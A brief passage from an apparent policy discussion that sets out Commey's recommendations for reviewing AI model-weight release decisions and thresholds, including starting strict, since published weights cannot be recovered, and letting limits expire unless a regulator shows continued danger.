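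Commey recommends reviewing a release decision when a new foreign model appears, when running costs fall, or when people are known to have removed a model's safeguards. Lawmakers could review the threshold in the same way and begin with a strict one, because they can relax it later but can't recover weights that a developer published under a looser rule. Researchers and small companies would have to do without some useful models in the meantime, so the limit should expire unless a regulator can show that the danger remains.
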